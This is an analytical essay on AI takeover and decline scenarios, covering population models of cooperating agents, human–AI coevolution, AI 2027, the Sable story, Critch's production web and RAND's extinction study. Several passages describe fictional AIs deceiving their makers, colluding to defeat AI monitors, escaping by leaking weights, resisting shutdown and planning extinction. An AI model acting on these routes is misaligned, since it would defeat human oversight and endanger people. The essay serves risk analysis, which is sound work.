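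Now suppose the agents share their discoveries and make one joint attempt per period. It succeeds with probability *p(N)*, which rises with the size of the population, and a success adds *κN* members. The equation becomes

*τ · dN/dt = N(κp(N) − μ)*.

The critical success rate is still *μ/κ*, but a large population may reach it when a small one does not. In that case, the agents die out below a critical population size and multiply above it, even though individual agents are no more capable in the larger population. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who reported with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

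Crawley and Tanaka get a formula for *p(N)* by treating the task as a search through branching possibilities. Each further step multiplies the number of paths to check, so doubling the number of agents lets them search only a fixed distance deeper. Each extra bit of depth solves the same fraction of the cases that remain unsolved. If a group of *N₀* agents succeeds with probability *p₀*, a group of *N* succeeds with probability

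*p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β)*,

where *β* measures how much the agents gain from working together. Setting this equal to *μ/κ* gives the critical population:

*N_crit = N₀ · [(1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)*.

In the paper's main example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, the critical rate is 20% and *β* is 0.035. The ratio in brackets is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125. Raising it to the power 1/0.035, or about 28.6, gives 28.9, and multiplying by 16 gives a threshold of about 463 agents. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would see a population that could only shrink, even though a population of 500 such agents could grow.

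The threshold is extremely sensitive to the inputs. It would be about 13,400 if *β* were half as large and about 86 if *β* were twice as large. If humans removed 15% of the agents per period instead of 10%, with *κ* at 0.5, the critical success rate would rise to 30% and the threshold to about 21,000. Faster removal could therefore help disproportionately.

Data for estimating *β* are scarce. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to OpenAI's published results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents on a security benchmark, and got values between 0.025 and 0.069 depending on how much reasoning the agents did. With the other inputs unchanged, the threshold would be between about 90 and 1,800. The benchmark doesn't measure whether agents can add members to a population, and three group sizes are too few to predict what thousands of agents would do. Crawley and Tanaka don't claim that existing populations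 are near a threshold. They recommend increasing the number of agents gradually and measuring their joint abilities at each stage, which is sensible given that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem.

### Different forms of cooperation

Crawley and Tanaka tried other assumptions about how work grows with the number of agents. If the agents duplicate some of one another's work, the threshold in one example rises from 463 to about 1,714. If a bottleneck limits the total amount of useful work, it rises to about 550, but when *β* is below 0.026 no population can grow, so there is no threshold. If agents in large groups hinder one another, only populations between about 761 and 2,610 grow, while larger ones shrink.

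The assumption that a success adds members in proportion to the existing population is just as important. If a success added 50 members regardless of the group's size, and the other inputs stayed the same, the population would settle at about 73. Smaller groups would grow towards that size and larger ones would shrink towards it. Cooperation would still help, but it wouldn't cause runaway growth.

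The model also assumes that everyone cooperates with everyone else. A united group of 1,000 agents is above the threshold of 463, but if it splits into four groups of 250 that don't share discoveries, all four shrink. Growth in the model therefore depends on unity as well as numbers. AI agents did organise themselves in July 2026, but one case cannot show how the benefits of cooperation grow with group size.

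Averages can mislead when all the agents succeed or fail together. With *κ* = 0.5 and *μ* = 0.1, the population is multiplied by 1.4 after a success and by 0.9 after a failure. At a success rate of 20%, the average multiple is exactly 1. But in a typical run of five periods, with one success and four failures, the population ends at 1.4 × 0.9⁴, or about 92% of its original size. The average is higher because a few lucky populations would grow very large. A typical population needs a success rate of about 24% to grow in the long run, which would raise the threshold from 463 to about 1,900.

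### AIs that depend on humans

The same compounding can favour AIs that help humans. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model competing lineages of AI, such as families of models. The instances in a lineage inherit the same tendencies and rely on the same weights and infrastructure, so a single failure can hit them all. Humans can restore instances after a failure and may favour those that have helped them.

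In this model, an "aligned" instance spends a fraction *c* of its resources on a service to humans, while a "self-directed" instance spends all of its resources on making more instances. The terms describe behaviour, and the AIs need not have any goals. Lineages whose behaviour helps them reproduce become more common.

Suppose a shared failure happens with probability *z* in each AI generation, humans restore only aligned instances, and AIs cannot restore themselves. If helping humans uses a fraction *c* of an aligned instance's resources, the lineage that grows fastest in the long run has an aligned share of *z/c*, up to a maximum of 100%. For example, if failures have a 5% chance per generation and helping humans uses 10% of an instance's resources, that share is one half.

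Suppose a self-directed instance leaves 2 successors in a normal generation and an aligned one leaves 1.8. After a failure, each aligned instance leaves 1 and each self-directed instance leaves none. A fully self-directed lineage grows fastest until the first failure and then disappears. A half-aligned lineage grows by a factor of 1.9 in a normal generation and shrinks by half in a failure, while a fully aligned lineage grows by a factor of 1.8 and stays the same size in a failure. Over 20 generations with one failure, the half-aligned lineage ends up about 40% larger than the fully aligned one. Alignment works like insurance, in that the lineage gives up some growth in normal generations to survive a failure.

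The insurance is worth less if humans make mistakes or AIs can recover without them. Let *s* be the probability that humans restore an aligned instance and 1 − *s* the probability that they restore a self-directed one. Let *h* be the AIs' ability to restore themselves, as a fraction of the humans' ability to restore them. The best aligned share is then

*z/c − (1 − z)(1 − s + h)/(2s − 1)*,

or zero if this is negative. With *s* = 90% and the same costs and failures as before, the share falls from 50% to 38% when *h* is zero, and to nothing once *h* exceeds about 32%.

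### When every copy does the same thing

In Lo and Zhao's main model, each instance acts independently, so a lineage can have aligned and self-directed members at the same time. An appendix covers the case where all instances in a lineage take the same action in each generation. The lineage can then no longer spread its risk, so its best strategy is either full alignment or none. The table uses the same costs and failure rate, with humans 90% accurate.

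| AIs' ability to restore themselves, relative to humans' | Aligned share if instances act independently | Aligned share if they act together |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 100% |
| 10% | 26% | 0% |
| 40% | 0% | 0% |

Alignment is harder to sustain when instances act together, because it disappears once *h* exceeds about 2.5%, compared with 32% for independent instances. But below 2.5%, the united lineage is fully aligned. Partial alignment may not be enough for humans to keep growing in number. If self-directed behaviour harmed humans as much as aligned behaviour helped them, and AIs became very numerous, more than half of the AIs' behaviour would have to be aligned. In the first row, only united instances would meet that condition.

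Rewards in normal times work for both united and independent lineages. If humans give aligned instances enough extra resources to make up for what they lose by helping, alignment is better for the lineage whether or not there is a failure, so natural selection favours full alignment. In this example, a reward worth at least 12.5% of an instance's normal output would be enough when humans reward the wrong instance 10% of the time.

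The model also treats humans as separate actors. Checking which AIs have been helpful takes effort, but everyone may benefit from the result. If the humans who check get no extra benefit, selection among humans gradually eliminates checking, and AIs lose their reason to help. A growing AI population can also spread human help too thinly. In one set of 1,000 simulations with the same starting conditions, human growth became secure within ten human generations in 52% of cases. The outcome of each simulation depended on when failures happened to occur.

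Lo and Zhao sampled 400,000 combinations of illustrative inputs for AIs that could not restore themselves, and only 2.4% produced enough alignment for human survival. When they relaxed four of the input ranges together, the figure rose to 99.7%. They warn that these percentages are not probabilities of real outcomes. In three simulated cases, the AIs took a median of 600 to 2,200 generations to evolve close to their long-run behaviour. A generation might last between three months and a year, so human decisions about which AIs to build could change the situation long before then.

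### Copies, rivals and allies

The three models use different meanings of "many AIs", and make different assumptions about everything else.

| | Lag-attack-defence | Population threshold | Human–AI coevolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AIs** | Rivals that seek power | Agents that try to add members | Competing lineages, each with many instances |
| **Cooperation** | None | None or complete | Instances act separately or identically |
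| **Humans** | Not in the fight | A constant rate of losses | Restore and reward AIs |
| **Most robust result** | A longer lag helps the leader | Small tests can miss growth in large groups that cooperate | Sufficient targeted rewards favour alignment |
| **More fragile result** | Takeoff time is irrelevant | Growth above the threshold is unlimited | Part of a lineage stays aligned as insurance |

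A company that runs ten thousand copies of one model has created a large population of AIs but perhaps no rivals. Following advice to increase the number of AIs could therefore lower the risk that one system dominates if the new AIs come from more independent developers, but raise the risk of runaway growth if they are copies that cooperate.

Cooperation can also prevent dominance. In the example with an attack time of 20 days, a defence time of 10 and a lag of 15, the leader defeats two followers that work separately. If the followers pool their work and finish a defence in 4 days, both survive because they are safe after 19 days. Humans would then face several powerful AIs instead of one, but those AIs would already have learned to work together.

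## What published takeover and decline scenarios assume

In a formal model, the modeller chooses the players before the analysis begins. A written scenario usually starts from the present world, with several AI companies, many governments and billions of people, so its writer has to explain how most of them lose influence over the outcome. The story relies on assumptions about AI power and unity at the steps where these actors drop out.

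### A story with one leading company

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) describe month by month how a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds superintelligence, which they define as an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The story has two endings, and in the one they found more plausible, nearly everyone dies in 2030.

OpenBrain starts three to nine months ahead of its competitors and uses its AIs to speed up its own research. Its American rivals drop out of the race in July 2027. Their new systems are only about as good as the one OpenBrain had in January, so they ask the government to slow OpenBrain down, but the President already supports the company. China's leading developer, DeepCent, stays in the race because spies steal the weights of an OpenBrain model. By September DeepCent is two months behind, but OpenBrain is then making a year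 of ordinary algorithmic progress every week, so the gap equals more than eight years of progress at the old pace.

OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, has goals of its own and secretly works against the company. An older model that monitors it finds signs of sabotage, and worried researchers ask for a pause. A committee of executives and officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, partly because the evidence is inconclusive and partly because a pause might let China win. Human institutions never get another good chance to stop it. A month later, Agent-4 builds a successor, Agent-5, to serve its own goals. The AI monitors fail because the older models can't follow what Agent-5 does and Agent-4 colludes with it.

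The last rival is DeepCent's AI, which is also misaligned. In 2028 it recognises what Agent-5 is doing and makes an agreement with it. The two AIs then design a common successor, Consensus-1. Both governments expect Consensus-1 to serve their countries, but it pursues a compromise between the two AIs' goals, much like the mergers Dai described. Once robots can run an economy without people, Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

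The plot of AI 2027 requires DeepCent to be so close behind OpenBrain that the committee is afraid to pause, and every other American company to be too far behind to offer a safer AI in place of Agent-4.

The copies of each model also have to stay united. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 as a "collective" that tries to preserve itself, even though no single copy minds being shut down. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute this to training in which huge teams of copies had to succeed together. They describe an earlier model, Agent-2, as poor at working in large organisations, so in their story unity grows with capability. No copy of Agent-4 informs on the others, and the evidence against it comes from tests and from probes of its internal activity.

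Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the leading AI's powers grow enormously while everyone else's defences hardly improve. By 2029 in the story, medicine can cure most diseases, yet people have no protection against an engineered one. By then humans also depend on Consensus-1 for their defences, which partly answers the objection, but only if nobody has a comparable AI that is independent of it.

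The story is also deadlier than what some of its writers expect to happen. In AXRP's podcast *50* (2026), Lifland gave a less than 50% chance that a misaligned AI in control would kill all humans, because keeping them alive would take so few of its resources. Many of his co-authors put the chance close to 50% when they wrote the story.

### What a closer race changes

Lifland told AXRP that the team chose a single leader because OpenAI seemed to be ahead when they began writing in early 2024. The race looked closer by the time they published, but showing a closer race would have meant rewriting much of the story. He now expects a close race and thinks the team could have foreseen it if they had guessed that no company would hold most of the computing power.

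He expects close competition to leave a smaller gap between the AIs that companies use internally and those they sell. Power would probably be less concentrated, and the AIs might have a wider range of goals, with some aligned and others not. But companies that distrust one another might take more risks. A small lead could still grow if the government favoured one company, or if the leader's better AI made chips worth more to it than to its rivals, so that it could buy theirs.

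Steven Veld describes such a race in AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). Two American companies start 2027 only a month behind OpenBrain. When a whistleblower reveals that Agent-4 may be misaligned, the President orders it and a competitor's model, Elara-3, to test each other. The results are ambiguous, but they convince the White House that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned, and the White House orders OpenBrain to shut it down. The shutdown sets America back less than it would in *AI 2027*, because another company has an AI that can take over the research.

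Agent-4 has already escaped by letting Chinese hackers steal a copy of its weights. It joins DeepCent's AI to form one organisation of several hundred thousand instances. It later posts its weights online and offers its services to dozens of governments that fear being left behind. Having several AIs therefore lets humans replace the dangerous one but may also give it an ally. The number of independent American developers also falls during the story, because two merge and the government then transfers most of OpenBrain's computing power to the merged company.

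Comparing the two stories doesn't isolate the effect of competition, because Veld also made Agent-4 more willing to resist, alignment slightly easier and the American government somewhat more competent. Any of these changes could account for part of the difference.

Most public criticism of *AI 2027* has been about its dates. The year in the title was its writers' single most likely year for AGI, and their median estimates were later. In 2025 the blogger titotal criticised the model behind the forecast. One version assumed that the length of coding tasks AIs can do keeps doubling, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many take 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months, so the task length becomes infinite in under four years, whether AIs start with tasks of an hour or a second. Lifland told AXRP that the team had changed its model in response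 to some of titotal's points, but he thought the critique was too dismissive of this kind of forecasting.

The writers' estimates have since moved in both directions. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that companies would rather keep than their human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. A few months later, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put real progress at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. The scenario had predicted that China would merge its AI projects into one in mid-2026, but this had apparently not happened.

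The same update accounts for the time retraining takes, which makes the fastest takeoffs less likely and so reduces the value of a two-month lead. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the team's follow-up essay proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, partly by spreading power across more companies and countries.

### Sable

Yudkowsky and the researcher Nate Soares tell a different story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A company called Galvanic trains Sable, an AI that remembers what it has learned. According to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable also performs better when it runs on more machines in parallel. Galvanic sets it to work on famous mathematical problems, using a huge number of chips at once. During this work, Sable realises that it wants things its makers don't want, and it finds a way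 to keep those goals through further training.

Galvanic then puts copies of Sable to work for customers. The copies secretly cooperate, and Sable escapes onto other computers, where it gathers money and human helpers. It releases a disease that causes cancer, and people give more and more computing power to the AI designing their treatments. With humanity weakened and dependent on it, Sable builds robots, makes itself far more intelligent and takes the planet's resources.

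Sable has no AI rivals from the start, because no other company has an AI as intelligent. The book's online answers to readers give one reason for this: "In part because it's realistic." Galvanic loses control during Sable's first long run because its safeguards don't detect what the AI is thinking. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, Yudkowsky and Soares defend this as consistent with how AI companies have behaved so far. They add that a more careful company would have required a story about a much smarter AI, which is harder to write.

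Sable's sudden jump in ability is the crucial assumption because, as in Bostrom's fast takeoff, it would leave competitors only months behind too late to respond. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, found the scenario needlessly dramatic when he reviewed the book. Yudkowsky and Soares reply to this kind of criticism in *Why did you pick this setup?* that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book, not on the details of the story. They sketch other possible openings, including one without a breakthrough, in which AI spreads gradually through the economy until, one ordinary Tuesday, the world passes the point at which "coordinated AIs" could push humanity aside. This version assumes that many systems act as one, rather than that a single system dominates.

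### Failure without a dominant AI

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote *What failure looks like* (2019) because he doubted that a single AI would surprise its makers and quickly overpower everyone. He describes two problems that could arise as society hands more decisions to AI.

The first scenario comes from the difference between what people want and what they can measure. Machine learning makes it easier to reach measurable targets. A police force can train an AI to reduce the number of reported crimes, for example, but the AI might succeed by discouraging people from reporting them. Companies can raise their profits and politicians their approval ratings in similar ways. At first people notice and correct the worst cases. Over time, the measures drift further from what people care about, and human reasoning can no longer redirect the combined effort of millions of AIs pursuing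 them. Humans gradually lose control of the future, which can happen without anyone dying.

In the second problem, training produces some influence-seeking AIs, because behaving well is a good way to gain influence. These AIs do useful work as long as humans can still punish them. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cascade of computer failures weakens human control, and many of them stop cooperating at about the same time. They don't need to plan this together, because each can see that the others are failing and that humans can no longer respond. This scenario therefore assumes correlated failures rather than unity, with many AIs turning on humans at once because they face the same situation. If the failures were spread evenly over thirty years, people could repair each one before the next.

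Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) describes a hypothetical "production web" of companies that automate their management because automated firms grow faster, and that increasingly trade with one another. Their owners are pleased with the profits, and regulators can't follow what the firms are doing. People eventually realise that the web no longer serves them, but by then it is well defended and they depend on it for their basic needs. It keeps using up resources humans need to live, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

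Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning the outcome doesn't depend on any particular actor. If one company refuses to automate, another takes its place. Suppose automated firms begin with 1% of the economy and grow by 30% a year, while other firms grow by 5%. The automated firms will make up half the economy after about 22 years, even if nobody wants this. If a tax reduced their growth to 5%, their share would stay at 1%. The story therefore requires that no government imposes such a tax, or that governments fear losing to countries that don't.

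The scenario also requires AIs that fail to serve their owners, or owners who can't act together. Christiano argued in the discussion of Critch's post that shareholders wouldn't want a company to use up the air they breathe. But each shareholder gets a full share of the profit and bears only a tiny part of the damage, so even an AI that served its owners faithfully might keep doing harm. Pollution already works this way, although governments have reduced some kinds by treaty.

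In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extend the argument from companies to culture and the state. They argue that institutions have served people partly because they needed people. Employers needed workers, governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas needed human minds to spread. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies and its security from machines can ignore its citizens with little risk, much as some oil-rich states can. Voting rights might survive for a time, but citizens could no longer use strikes, tax revolts and mutinies to help protect them. Changes in one area would also weaken resistance in the others, for example if AI companies used their wealth to shape both the law and public opinion.

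Well-aligned AIs might prevent this by warning their users and helping them organise, but that depends on whom the AIs serve. If most of the powerful AIs obey governments and companies, they could be perfectly aligned with their operators and still make everyone else powerless.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) generalizes the contrast between takeover and decline. In the decisive type, a single source, superintelligence, causes an abrupt event whose effects spread almost everywhere and reinforce themselves, leading to extinction or permanently crippling humanity. In the accumulative type, many AI systems cause smaller harms that each damage only part of society at first. Together, these harms wear down society's ability to recover until one further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

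Her example is set in 2040. Automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos and targeted propaganda have destroyed trust, and badly secured household devices have given criminals an easy way into important networks. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The attack might have done much less damage in a healthy society, which could have kept order while it repaired its power stations.

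AI could raise the risk of permanent collapse by weakening institutions, even if it doesn't make severe shocks more frequent. Suppose a society suffers one severe shock per decade and has a 0.1% chance of never recovering from each one. Over fifty years, its risk of permanent collapse is about 0.5%. If weaker institutions raise the chance per shock to 5%, the fifty-year risk is about 23%.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that today's world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 spread and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that damage can spread, but weaker evidence that it would be permanent, since most economies recovered within a few years. Her scenario explains more clearly how a disaster could become global than why no surviving region could rebuild.

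Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity an advantage, because it reflects how the world works and could guide the search for early warnings. But she leaves the critical thresholds to later research. Without them, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the hypothesis, because any number of harmless years could mean that the threshold is further away.

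The accumulative path also differs from gradual disempowerment. Society breaks down in Kasirzadeh's example, while in Kulveit and colleagues' account the economy might keep growing and public services might keep working. Tests of whether institutions can survive a crisis could therefore miss gradual disempowerment completely.

### The assumptions side by side

The table compares these scenarios on the six assumptions that models with one AI opponent usually need. "Takeover story" means the race ending of *AI 2027*.

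| | Takeover story | Sable | Christiano | Critch | Gradual disempowerment | Kasirzadeh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI side united** | Yes, through shared training and a merger | Yes, copies of one model | No, but failures coincide | No | No | No |
| **Humans united or outmatched** | Divided, then outmatched | Outmatched | Dependent on AI | Divided by competition | Dependent on AI | Divided and distrustful |
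| **AI power** | Superintelligent within a year | One sudden jump, then more growth | Grows gradually | Grows gradually | Grows gradually | Can stay limited |
| **Stable, coherent goals** | Yes, by Agent-5 | Yes | Only for AIs that seek influence | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| **No rival AI resists** | The only strong rival joins | No equal exists | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
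| **Little delay** | Research is fast, robots take two years | Expansion takes time but goes unnoticed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| **Extra assumption** | A pause seems too costly | One company makes the breakthrough | People can't correct bad targets in time | Nobody can stop the competition | Institutions stop needing people | Society can't recover |

The decline stories drop most of the assumptions about AI but make stronger ones about human society. They assume that voters, regulators and courts fail for decades, even though they can see at least some of the damage as it happens. The takeover stories assume only a short period of human failure, but against a much more capable opponent.

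Delay also matters differently in the two kinds of scenario. In *AI 2027*, the AIs spend more than two years building up industry after humans have lost. Lifland said on AXRP that the AIs lose little by waiting because they are confident that nobody will take back control. The delay would help humans only if they noticed the danger, so the takeover doesn't have to be fast as long as the AIs can keep their plans secret.

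Some safety measures would also be less useful in the decline stories. If the problem is one misaligned AI, shutting it down might be enough, but in Critch's story, shutting down the worst company mostly benefits its competitors. However, a slow decline would give humans many chances to change course. A takeover might be less likely but deserve more urgent attention, because people might have only one chance to prevent it.

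### Why a detailed story can mislead

These scenarios serve different purposes. Kokotajlo and colleagues aimed for "predictive accuracy". They held about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants played out possible events, and collected comments from more than 100 people. Even so, Lifland recalled giving the goals they chose for the AIs only a 10% or 20% chance of being right. They added a more hopeful second ending partly because they worried that a single ending would make them seem too confident. Yudkowsky and Soares use their story to illustrate an argument, and write in *Resources for Part II* that it "isn't a prediction". The other stories also mostly illustrate arguments, by showing how a failure could happen.

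Adding a detail to a story can lower its probability but never raise it, because A and B together can't be more probable than A alone. These reductions accumulate over many steps, as they did over the five premises of the argument for one dominant AI. But readers may find a long story more convincing than a one-line summary, because each step seems to explain the next.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this effect in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In their best-known experiment, 142 students read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students were asked which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second, although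 every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

Some people may read "bank teller" as meaning one who isn't a feminist, in which case their answer isn't a mistake. But 57% still made the error when the first option said that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the feminist movement. The format of the question also matters. In a problem about heart attacks, errors fell from 65% to 25% when the researchers asked how many of 100 men fitted each description instead of asking for percentages.

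Another of their experiments is closer to AI forecasting. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would completely suspend relations that year. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The combination was less likely than the suspension alone, but it was rated more than three times as likely because the invasion gave the analysts a reason for the break in relations.

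Nobody seems to have published the same test with AI scenarios. Researchers could ask one group to estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2040, and a second group to estimate the chance that spies steal an AI's weights, a committee votes against a pause, and AI then causes extinction by 2040. If the second group gave higher estimates, the story would be misleading them. The result would matter in practice because people in power read these scenarios. Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios.

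It is a mistake to think that extinction by one particular route is more likely than extinction overall. A reader who raises their estimate of extinction after reading a scenario hasn't necessarily made this mistake. Someone who had never thought of an AI taking over through the company that built it has learned of a new route, and should consider extinction somewhat more likely than before.

Leaving out every unlikely event can also make a scenario misleading. Lifland pointed out on the AXRP podcast that if something very strange has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the likelier option will never include it. Over three years, the chance of at least one such event is about 67%. A realistic scenario should therefore contain some surprises, even though each of them will probably be wrong.

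Yudkowsky discussed these experiments in work on judging global risks long before he wrote about Sable. He and Soares argue in *Resources for Part II* that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it, because many paths lead to the same outcome. If twenty separate paths to extinction each have a 2% chance, extinction has a 40% chance, even though each story about it is probably false.

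But the paths may share an assumption. If all twenty require one AI to overpower its rivals, and there is only a 25% chance that any AI can, their combined probability can't be more than 25%. Writing another eighty stories with the same assumption wouldn't raise that limit. It would be more informative to vary the assumption, as Veld did with the number of leading companies. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by the European think tank CFG, does this by design, basing its five scenarios on two variables, one of which is whether automated research makes AI improve rapidly.

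## Feasibility studies: how much power a catastrophe would take

Accounts of AI catastrophe for general readers often don't distinguish between large loss of life, loss of human control and extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists weapons in the hands of bad actors, attacks on infrastructure and rogue systems that resist shutdown. All of these could be terrible, but none would necessarily kill everyone.

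Specialists also differ on how many people must die for an event to count. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies events that kill all or almost all humans. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would probably qualify, although about 800,000 people would survive. Researchers at RAND, an American organisation known for its work on national security, counted only events that kill everyone.

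*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three permanent outcomes: extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors can never recover, and a permanent loss of meaningful human influence over the future. The claim that an outcome is permanent needs separate evidence, because a society that has not recovered after fifty years might still recover after a hundred.

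The table gives a rough idea of what the AI side would need for each outcome.

| Outcome | Power | Unity | Physical reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Large loss of life** | Can be modest | None | One route to harm, such as control of an essential service or a person who follows the AI's advice |
| **Loss of human control** | Enough to defeat governments or make them dependent | High for a sudden seizure, none for a gradual decline | Influence over armies, networks or the people who run them |
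| **Permanent loss of control** | Enough to defeat every later attempt to regain it | Enough that no AI hands power back | Lasting control of energy, chips and repair, through robots or obedient workers |
| **Extinction** | Enough to reach the last survivors or make the planet uninhabitable | High for a deliberate campaign, perhaps none for a side effect of industry | Worldwide, and able to continue after human industry has stopped |

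Sienicki and Sienicki add the risk of a permanent outcome following a catastrophe to the risk of one without a catastrophe. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of causing a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and humanity would then have a 95% chance of avoiding all three permanent outcomes. Catastrophes therefore contribute 0.5%. If there is also a 2% chance that humans permanently lose their influence without any catastrophe, the total is 2.5%. Food stores and spare power stations could reduce only the 0.5% from catastrophes, which is a fifth of the total.

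Multiplying the chances of avoiding each outcome would be a mistake because the outcomes can overlap and share causes. If humanity had a 90% chance of avoiding each of the three outcomes, its chance of avoiding them all could be anywhere from 70% to 90%.

### Large failures without coordination

AIs that share a model, data or operating conditions can make the same mistake at the same time, even if they don't communicate. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish this from a cascade, in which one failure causes the next. For example, a power cut might stop the telephones, and engineers without telephones might take longer to restore the power. A cascade can continue after the AI that made the original mistake has stopped running.

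Suppose 100 electricity companies each have a 1% chance per year of a serious AI failure. Together they average one failure a year, whether they use different models or the same one. If the failures are independent, the chance of ten or more in a year is less than one in ten million. If all the companies use one model and always fail together, the chance that all 100 fail in a year is 1%. The damage would probably be more than 100 times that of a single failure, because no neighbouring company could send power or engineers.

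A modeller who looks only for AIs that conspire would miss this danger. However, shared faults are much less useful for a takeover, because AIs that break down together are not carrying out a plan. Sienicki and Sienicki give no probability for such a disaster, and note that showing how a failure could spread does not show that humanity could never recover from it.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

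RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Its lead author, the scientist Michael Vermeer, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. Vermeer and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They tried to disprove it by asking only whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, disease or changes to the climate, not whether it would want to.

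One feasibility study found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. The death toll would still make such a war one of the worst events in history.

Vermeer and colleagues considered a pandemic a plausible extinction threat, but could not determine whether it was a likely one. The main obstacle is that the AI would have to reach every community that isolated itself. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population. If 5,000 were enough, an attack would have to kill all but one person in 1.6 million.

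RAND's researchers thought ordinary climate change would not cause extinction either, because people could move to places that remained habitable. But mass production of much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), RAND called this "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though it was unclear what an AI would contribute. An AI would have to direct industry on a large scale and hide both the work and its effects from international monitoring.

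In every scenario, the AI would need four things:

1. the aim of causing human extinction;
2. control of the physical systems that create the threat;
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection;
4. the ability to survive and keep working without human maintainers.

RAND concluded that extinction was plausible in these scenarios only if someone or something deliberately tried to cause it, and that even then the obstacles would be large. Vermeer nevertheless thinks that people could build an AI with all four properties, perhaps unintentionally. He opposes stopping AI development and recommends AI safety research, fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most dangerous gases and better monitoring for pandemics.

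A study of three methods cannot rule out that a more capable AI would find others. But some obstacles, such as isolated survivors and unattended power stations, would apply to almost any method. An attacker could also combine methods. The Sociable quotes RAND's observation that a disease might not need to be as deadly if nuclear strikes followed it, and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

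A more serious limitation is that an AI could take control first. Conquerors seldom need to kill most of a population. The German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940 killed about 1,150 of the Netherlands' roughly 9 million inhabitants, and the Dutch army surrendered the same day. An AI that already ruled the world would no longer have to hide its plans and could take centuries to carry them out. The obstacles RAND identified therefore protect humans best against a sudden attack by an AI that is not yet in control.

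### An AI that still needs people

If everyone died tomorrow, today's AIs would soon stop running, because power stations need people to operate them and supply fuel and spare parts. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, calls murdering all humans "suicide" for an AI in this position. It says an AI chip lasts about five to seven years. Replacing one requires a global supply chain, and much of the necessary knowledge exists only in the minds of engineers who learned it on the job.

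An AI would not have to keep the whole industry going, though. If it could survive on 1% of the world's AI chips, and a sixth of the working chips failed each year, it would have about 25 years to learn to make new ones. Electricity would be a more urgent problem, but a small data centre needs far less of it than the world's data centres now use. The AI would still be taking a large risk, because one missing part or skill could make the plan fail.

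The AI could reduce the risk by practising first. AI Impacts argues that humans would notice an AI learning to run chip factories and power grids much more easily than one lying about its goals. That seems less reassuring if companies are paying for the AI to do this work. A fully automated chip factory would look like a commercial success and would not reveal what the AI meant to do later.

An AI could instead keep the workers. AI Impacts thinks that persuading or enslaving everyone with the relevant skills would be much harder than winning over a small chosen group, since people with those skills live in many countries and hold different beliefs. But rulers have always depended on farmers and soldiers, and most kept power anyway. An AI's dependence on human labour therefore protects people much better from extinction than from a permanent loss of control.

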